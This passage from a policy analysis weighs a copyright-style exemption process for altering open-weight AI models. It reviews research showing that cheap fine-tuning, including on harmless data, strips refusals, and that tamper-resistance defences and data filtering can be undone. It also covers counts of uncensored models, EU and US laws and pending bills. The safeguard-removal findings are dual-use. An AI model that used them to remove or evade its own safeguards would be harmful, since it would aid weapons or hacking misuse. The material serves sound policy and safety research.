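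A law that required permission to alter AI models would face a similar challenge, and a law that required permission to publish them could face a stronger one. The government could not so easily compare publication to trespass, because a person who posts altered weights is communicating with others. Whether courts would treat a file of weights as speech is a separate question.

### Who makes the decision?

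The Librarian of Congress formally adopts the exemptions, but the Register makes nearly all the decisions. Weinberg found that a Librarian had rejected a Register's recommendation only once. In 2010 the Register advised against an exemption that would let blind people and others with print disabilities use text-to-speech software on locked e-books, and the Librarian granted it anyway.

Both offices have been in dispute since May 2025. President Trump removed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, and named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. The administration then tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, the Register. Her office had just published a draft report that questioned whether training AI on copyrighted works is always fair use. Perlmutter sued, arguing that Blanche was not validly appointed and could not remove her.

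In September 2025 an appeals court let Perlmutter stay in office while the case continued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to remove her in the meantime, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). Its two-sentence order did not decide who was right. The case's title still describes Blanche as "the person claiming to be acting librarian of Congress". The administration has since asked the appeals court to let it remove her during the appeal, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

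The dispute could affect the tenth round, which needs a Register to write the recommendation and a Librarian to adopt the rule in October 2027. If nobody has settled who the lawful Librarian is by then, a company that dislikes an exemption might argue that the person who signed it had no authority. Companies can already challenge exemptions in court as unreasonable, as medical device makers did.

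### What would H.R. 6028 change?

The president currently appoints the Librarian, who has traditionally chosen the Register. Under the bill, House and Senate leaders would choose the Librarian and the president would choose the Register, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). The Senate would have to confirm the Register, according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *House Passes Legislative Branch Improvements Legislation* (2026).

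The House passed the bill by voice vote on 8 June 2026, and the Senate received it the next day. LegiScan's *US HB6028* showed no further action as of early September. In the Senate, the bill would need enough support from both parties to overcome a filibuster. A similar proposal in 2017 passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A second House bill with the same title, H.R. 10204, went to committee on 1 September, according to PolicySoup's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*.

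Morgan Griffith, the Republican who sponsored H.R. 6028, says it would keep the executive branch from interfering in agencies that belong to Congress. But it would increase the president's control over the Copyright Office. Supporters think this is appropriate because the Office administers copyright law, which is largely executive work. Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee, backed the bill after changes that included a transition period.

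The Re:Create Coalition, whose members include EFF and the American Library Association, wants the Copyright Office to stay within the Library of Congress and has cited the triennial rulemaking as one reason. Roll Call reports that Bob Goodlatte, who proposed the 2017 bill as a congressman, has lobbied on the new one for Disney. Disney also has an interest in the rulemaking, since it belongs to the Motion Picture Association, which opposed exemptions in 2024.

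If the powers that the bill transfers to the Register include adopting exemptions, a presidential appointee would both recommend and adopt them, and the Librarian could no longer overrule the Register, as happened in 2010. That check has mattered only once in more than two decades, so the change in how the Register is appointed is probably more important. A Register appointed by the president might find it harder to publish an unwelcome report on AI or to refuse an exemption that the administration wanted.

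Congress would face the same problem if it created a body to approve changes to AI models. It might try to protect the body's leaders by letting the president fire them only for good cause. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can remove members of agency boards despite such protections. In a related case, the Federal Reserve's governors kept at least a right to some process before removal. An AI regulator could not count on similar treatment, so Congress would have to rely more on published evidence, written reasons and court review.

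## How well do safeguards survive once weights are released?

A regulator deciding which changes to allow would need to know how those changes affect a model's safeguards. Researchers have tested this repeatedly and found fairly consistent results. People can remove a released model's refusals cheaply, and people who mean no harm sometimes weaken them by accident. Training models to resist later changes has mostly failed. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, but only for some kinds of dangerous knowledge.

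### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model first learns from a huge body of text, which may include virology papers and accounts of computer attacks. Developers then train it to refuse some requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of what it learned in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

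A little more training can therefore remove the refusals without making the model much less capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, two of which used only harmless data. It scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, and counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. All 21 were fairly small, with at most about 8 billion weights, but two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, reached 0.88 and 0.93 in a shorter experiment.

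Some models are released with few safeguards, and a ban on removing safeguards would do nothing about a model that never had them. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology that could help make weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of the tasks.

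### Losing safeguards by accident

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on harmless medical exam questions lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests to between 62% and 67%. Fine-tuning on a general set of harmless instructions had a similar effect.

Screening data for harmful content before training on it wouldn't necessarily protect a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken them.

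Adapting a model to a specialty doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. Safety got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but consistently improved in UltraMedical. Accidental damage to safeguards tends to be milder than deliberate damage. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

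Still, this is awkward for a rule that sorts people by purpose, as the copyright exemptions do. A teacher who decrypts a disc for a lesson doesn't release the whole film by mistake, but the hospital could have an excellent purpose and still end up with a model that answers requests the original would have refused. That may matter little while only its own staff use the model to draft letters, but it matters more if the hospital publishes the model.

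The purpose of a change also becomes harder to check. Someone who wanted weaker refusals could fine-tune a model on harmless data and call the result an accident. An inspector who compared the original and modified models would see that the refusals had weakened, but not whether this was intended.

A rule could depend on the result of a change as well as its purpose, for example by requiring people to run a standard safety test before they share a fine-tuned model. Someone whose model failed the test would have some ways to fix it. *RefusalGuard* proposes a fine-tuning method that tries to preserve refusals, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch for models that are already fine-tuned. But a developer can't make anyone use these methods once the weights are public, so they would help a careful hospital but wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

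### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers would prefer safeguards that last whether or not a user is trying to remove them. During safety training, a developer can simulate an attacker retraining the model and adjust the weights so that such attempts work less well. Circuit breaking instead scrambles the internal activity that dangerous topics produce, so that the model can't use what it has learned about them.

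Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that these defences do much worse when somebody other than their inventors tests them. Inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands of rounds of harmful training data or more. In outside tests, even the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. (In each step, the training program makes one small adjustment to the weights after processing a batch of examples.)

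Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they applied seven defences to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. A defence called TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, reduced the worst harmfulness score of one Llama 3 model by 0.12, but the safeguards still failed. The model also scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version, so few people would want to use it.

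The defences did better against a weak attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful. A carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might protect a user whose data contains a few harmful examples, but they wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering training data is meant to stop a model from acquiring knowledge that a refusal would only hide. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

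The researchers listed terms, such as "pathogen", that often appear in papers on dangerous biology, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training set. In the final phase of training, a weaker version used a second program to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

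The team tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology, as a stand-in for real weapons instructions. On the harder form of this test, the filtered models scored about as badly as guessing would, while their general knowledge seemed unaffected.

Next, the researchers tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing defences. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, a test that matters to users like the hospital. This quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

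Filtering is weak against users who supply the information a model lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, the model could answer questions about the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that somebody who can already find the right papers may not gain much from the model's help. But a model might still explain a paper that its reader couldn't follow.

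Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, and those facts come from a small part of its training data, whereas it needs no special facts to write abuse or comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Computer security is a difficult case because, as Casper and colleagues point out, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

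### What does it cost to undo a filter?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest filtered model was about as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Restoring the filtered medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as restoring knowledge that a leading "unlearning" method had removed from a trained model.

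Filtering can also make a model less useful to honest users. In the same experiment, the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from the US medical licensing exam, so the hospital would have no use for them. Filtering out only weapons-related biology would do less damage, but vaccine researchers might still find the model less useful.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, less encouraging test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability.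 Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost at most about $80 in computing.

Maiwald and colleagues also calculate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much training. They expected good data to be harder to get, since the harmless biology data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. That seems plausible for unpublished expert instructions, but less so for viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases.

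Filtering is therefore the most durable defence so far, but it probably delays people with the right data and skills by only hours or days. It may do more to stop people who lack them. The developer also has to choose it before training begins, so a regulator can't ask for it after a model is released.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

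Further training brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving the model's general ability. The team then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The hacking version barely improved and remained behind o3. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly.

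OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group found the altered versions were also below that level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

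The study also offers weak evidence that partial filtering has little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material on a subject still leaves the model plenty to learn from.

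OpenAI's approach is much more informative than counting refusals in the released version, because it measures what a model can do after its safeguards are removed. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the threshold and made the decision. It also compared its altered model with other companies' unaltered ones, which understates what those models could do if altered too. Wallace and colleagues warn that if each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

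Few developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for popular open-weight models that ten organizations released in 2025. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, but only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of what tampering could do. None mentioned training models to resist tampering.

### How many altered models are in circulation?

Most people who share open models use the website Hugging Face, which already hosted two million by August 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 collections of files there that are connected with removing safeguards:

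| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Models merged from others | 547 |
| Data sets for harmful training | 178 |

The compressed copies, which run on cheaper computers, outnumber the originals by more than two to one. So most people who post these models are passing on an existing alteration. The same study found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models.

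An earlier count, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only about 17% of them as breaking its content policy. The two counts used different methods, so they can't show how fast the number is growing.

Nobody knows how many people use these models. The 2025 study reports an average of about 15,000 downloads per model, but *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains why download counts are unreliable. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, and a company may download it once and serve it to thousands of customers.

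Whichever count is right, uncensored models are a small share of the models people post, so a general ban on altered models would mostly affect people who adapt models for ordinary uses.

### Can anyone trace a model to its parent?

People often alter models that others have already altered. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models altered at least twice. An uploader may say which model they started from, but someone with a reason to hide it can leave it out.

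Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare the weights of two models to see whether they were trained independently. A single comparison takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. The tests also work poorly on models merged from several parents and on models trained to imitate another model's answers. Developers can hide an identifying pattern, or watermark, in a model, but ordinary fine-tuning or compression can make it undetectable.

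A regulator that suspected one model was derived from another could probably check whether it was, but couldn't count on finding every model derived from a given original. Even a clear match would identify the original developer but not the person who removed the safeguards.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

The danger of an altered model depends on how capable it was to begin with. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 is the successor to the model that refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. Between January and May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months on a broader measure of ability.

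How far open models lag behind the frontier depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests in mid-2026 and found a gap of about four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

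A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't received them yet.

AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before anyone can get similar abilities without the safeguards. Regulators also have little time. The copyright process takes more than a year to grant a new exemption, and by then open models would probably have overtaken the closed models that led when the petition was filed.

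### What people gain from altering models

With the weights, the hospital can fine-tune the model on its own letters, run it without sending patient records to another company, and rely on it not to change. AISI lists all of these advantages and adds that some safety research, including some of its own, is possible only with access to the weights.

With open weights, a researcher who thinks that one part of a model produces deceptive answers can change that part and see whether the answers change. A hosted model doesn't usually allow this. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best then available. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study what the filtering had changed inside them.

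Nearly everything known about how long safeguards last also comes from people who tried to remove them. Hossain and colleagues had to break defences to show that they failed, and outside tests like theirs showed how far inventors had overrated their own methods. A law against removing safeguards would have made this work illegal unless the law exempted research. Some researchers already face obstacles without such a law. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some use legal terms or technical barriers that hinder this testing.

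## What other laws apply to people who modify models?

Neither the European Union nor the United States seems to have a general law against modifying open-weight models. The EU's AI Act puts duties on people who make very large changes to a model. Three US states regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, but hardly regulate what other people do with a model afterwards. A Senate bill announced on 3 December 2026 comes closest to a ban that could have exemptions, because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

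### When does a modifier become a provider in the EU?

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model. Providers must document how they trained the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents.

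A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model could in principle become a provider too. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, calls anyone who adapts a model already on the market, typically to specialize it, a "downstream modifier". In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a downstream modifier takes on a provider's duties. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the modification has to cause a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

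The indicator applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when a developer fine-tunes its own model, however heavily, the result counts as the same model and the developer's existing duties continue. An outsider whose changes meet the indicator has duties only for the modification. For example, they would document the data they added but not the original training, which they may know very little about.

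Becoming a provider doesn't make the modification unlawful. Modifiers don't need the Commission's permission to fine-tune a model, so an exemption could only relieve them of paperwork and safety duties.

### How much fine-tuning would it take?

A common estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Two are used to run the model forward to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

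Suppose the hospital has 20,000 discharge letters averaging 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and trains a model with 70 billion weights on them once:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the developer originally trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that took:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is 500,000 times the hospital's total. The hospital would need ten billion letters to reach that figure.

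The difference in cost is just as large. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the hospital's job would cost about $6 in computing, and a modification large enough to meet the threshold would cost about $3 million.

Removing a model's safeguards costs much closer to $6. By the same estimate, even the long fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Someone who edits the weights to suppress refusals may do no training at all.

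A compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify people who have in effect built a new model, but it misses nearly everyone who removes safeguards. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the threshold, and the Commission seems content with that.

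Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original model took. If they can't estimate it, they use a fixed threshold instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The 70-billion-weight model took less than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the act presumes systemic risk, so the lower threshold would probably apply. That threshold, 3.3 × 10²² operations, is about one sixty-third of the one based on the computing the model actually took. A company doing heavy retraining could therefore become a provider because the original developer kept its training details secret. The hospital's job would still be about 8,000 times too small to make it a provider.

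### Could removing safeguards count anyway?

The law firms and the Commission describe the test for when a modifier becomes a provider slightly differently. WilmerHale calls the one-third compute threshold indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge adds that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

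Under the FAQ's reading, someone who spends $6 removing a powerful model's refusals isn't a provider. On the flexible reading, a regulator could argue that they are, because the change significantly increases the model's systemic risk.

The flexible reading fits the term "systemic risk" better, since a model that will help someone build a weapon is more dangerous than one that refuses. But the act defines systemic risk by reference to a model's most advanced capabilities, and removing refusals leaves those largely unchanged. To adopt the flexible reading, the Commission would also have to explain why it was departing from its own FAQ. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could eventually settle the question. For now, a person who removes safeguards with little compute probably doesn't have a provider's duties.

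Establishing that a modifier is a provider might not help the regulator much. The modifier would then have to give the Commission a risk assessment, but this could be hard to enforce because many people who post altered models use pseudonyms.

### What do three US states ask of developers?

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it later amended to resemble California's law, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

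California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois based much of its law on theirs. Training the model in the hospital example took about a sixteenth of that, so the California and New York laws would not cover even its original developer.

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the duty to publish a framework from January 2028.

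All three states also require a public report when a developer deploys a new or modified frontier model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois counts only substantial modifications. New York uses the same word and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what is substantial.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines deployment broadly enough to include publishing weights. A developer deploys a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". When a large developer does this, it must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks. The Act doesn't expressly require the developer to test what people could do by altering the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But because the Act treats modification as a normal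 part of deployment, an assessment that assumed everyone would leave the safeguards in place would be hard to defend.

New York and Illinois also make large developers explain how they protect their weights from unauthorized modification. That duty covers only weights the developer hasn't released.

### Do the state laws reach someone who downloads a model?

At first sight, California's and New York's frontier AI laws might apply to people who modify models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that computing power used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that these changes could push a model over the threshold even if the original training did not.

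Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and adds another 2 × 10²⁴, which puts the finished model above the threshold. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold themselves. This company has used only 2% of that amount, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California's law as covering those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, which also fits the original developer much better than a downloader.

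A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even that bill would not have covered ordinary fine-tuning such as the hospital's.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Multiple of the hospital's job |
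|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| EU, a third of the example model's training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 800,000 |
| California's SB 1047, for fine-tuned models (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7 million |
| California and New York, for frontier models | 10²⁶ | 24 million |

Later changes mostly narrowed the state laws. While SB 53 was still a bill, its supporters responded to opposition by excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a second California State Assembly analysis. New York dropped a rule about distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Cooley adds that it also dropped a threshold based on training cost.

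New York's reporting rules do mention modification by outsiders. A critical safety incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it. This plainly covers someone stealing and altering private weights. With published weights, it is unclear which changes are unauthorized. Licences differ on whether users may remove safety measures, so the same change might be unauthorized for one model and allowed for another. The developer might never hear about the change, although members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

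Only New York's attorney general can sue under these provisions, and only large developers face the civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. A developer whose model helped cause a disaster could blame the person who altered it, but the act itself doesn't let the state penalize that person.

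A red-teamer who removes a model's safeguards on a laptop in New York therefore needs no exemption from this law. The law does include some permanent exceptions, which no one has to file to renew. One covers academic research on AI at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Under another, giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can have people test it before publishing a report.

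### What would the federal bills add?

Three major proposals on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Its original version, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards and focus on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would set no binding federal safety standards, and neither version targets people who fine-tune small models.

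The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal standards. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

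The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability is hard to assign when someone else has altered the model. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards, and the altered copy breaks into a business's network while doing an unrelated task. If the company is liable, it has a strong reason not to publish weights, and withholding them would also hurt the hospital and the researchers who depend on them. If only the stranger is liable, the company has less reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove, and the victim may be left suing someone who can't pay. Congress could divide the liability, for example by making the company pay only if it failed to test for changes it should have expected.

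Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, comes closest to the structure of Section 1201. It would make releasing an advanced model unlawful unless the government approved it first. But the developer would seek approval for a particular model, whereas a copyright exemption covers everyone who uses a class of works for a stated purpose.

The effect on open-weight models would depend largely on whether an altered copy counts as a new release. If it did, the hospital might need approval before sharing its discharge-letter model with another hospital. Congress could avoid this by covering only people who had themselves used a very large amount of computing, as New York does, but then anyone could remove an approved model's safeguards and post the result without approval. Requiring approval only for altered versions that fail a safety test would better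 distinguish the hospital's model from one stripped of its safeguards.

The power to block a release is most useful before the weights are public, because an order can't recall copies that people already have. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That delay is about three times as long as open models have recently lagged behind closed ones on cybersecurity, so open models could match today's best closed ones well before those measures took effect.

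### Banning the harm instead of the change

Legislators can also ban a harmful product without restricting modification. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

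This approach avoids having to measure how much a model has changed. A harmful app does the same harm whether its maker fine-tuned an open image model for an hour or spent millions training a new one. The hospital can keep changing its model without checking a threshold or filing a petition.

A business that sells an app is also easier to find than a person who alters a file at home, because the business needs customers and a way to take payment. The AI Act generally puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law has to deal with many of those cases. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but it doesn't regulate the apps or models used to make them.

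Banning a harm works best when victims can recognize it and complain. It works less well when a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because the help may go unnoticed until it is too late to prevent the damage. Governments can still punish the people responsible, but they also have good reason to control the most dangerous models before release.

Even a ban on a particular harm can need an exemption for testers. A red-teamer who checks whether an image model can produce child abuse material risks committing a serious crime if it does. In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing the law to let authorized testers, including AI developers and child-protection groups, run these tests. The proposal is a closer precedent for AI red-teaming than most of the copyright exemptions, because the test itself could break a clear ban. Testers would also need official authorization, whereas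 security researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the copyright exemption.

### What do the hosting sites allow?

Most people get altered models from a website, so the site's rules can affect them sooner than any statute. Hugging Face has a content policy and can restrict or remove a model, as it did in June 2022 with GPT-4chan, an open language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse. The site doesn't usually do this to models altered to stop refusing requests, and it has flagged few of the uncensored models it hosts.

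In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people. This content rule is simple to apply because a moderator can often see from a model's name and sample pictures whom it depicts. But it blocks harmless uses, such as an actor sharing a model of their own face.

GitHub, which hosts many of the programs for altering models, looks more at purpose. Its policy allows security research with tools that could also do harm, but not using the site to support an attack in progress. In October 2020, GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after the record industry's trade association claimed under Section 1201 that it circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher. GitHub restored the program a few weeks later and promised that technical and legal experts would review future claims of this kind. It also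 said it would side with the programmer when a claim was ambiguous. An AI developer who tried to use Section 1201 against a program for removing refusals would have to persuade those reviewers that a refusal is an access control.

These sites can change a rule in days and act against an altered model without proving that anyone broke the law. Unlike the Copyright Office, they have no duty to hear evidence from both sides or publish their reasons. Someone whose upload a site rejects can usually post it elsewhere, which limits the harm to a researcher whom the site has misjudged but equally helps people who misuse models.

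## How would an exemption process for model changes perform?

No US legislature appears to be considering a ban on removing safeguards from published models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* is an August 2026 review by disclose.io, a project that presses organizations to publish rules for reporting security flaws. It covers ten state bills on frontier AI, four of which are now law. All ten put duties on large developers, and none creates an offence for researchers.

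To test an exemption process, we therefore have to invent a ban, which we base on Section 1201 wherever possible.

### The imaginary law

Suppose Congress passed a law with these terms:

- Developers of the most capable open-weight models register their safeguards against listed dangers, such as help with weapons or serious hacking.
- Nobody may change a model in a way that substantially weakens a registered safeguard, whether or not they meant to.
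- Nobody may distribute a model altered in this way, or a tool for altering one.
- Every three years, an agency may grant exemptions from the ban on making changes, but not from the ban on distribution.

Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder a lawful use now or within three years. The agency weighs the Copyright Office's five factors, but replaces the fourth, harm to the market for copyrighted works, with danger to the public. The ban starts only when the first exemptions are ready, as Congress arranged for the copyright ban in 1998.

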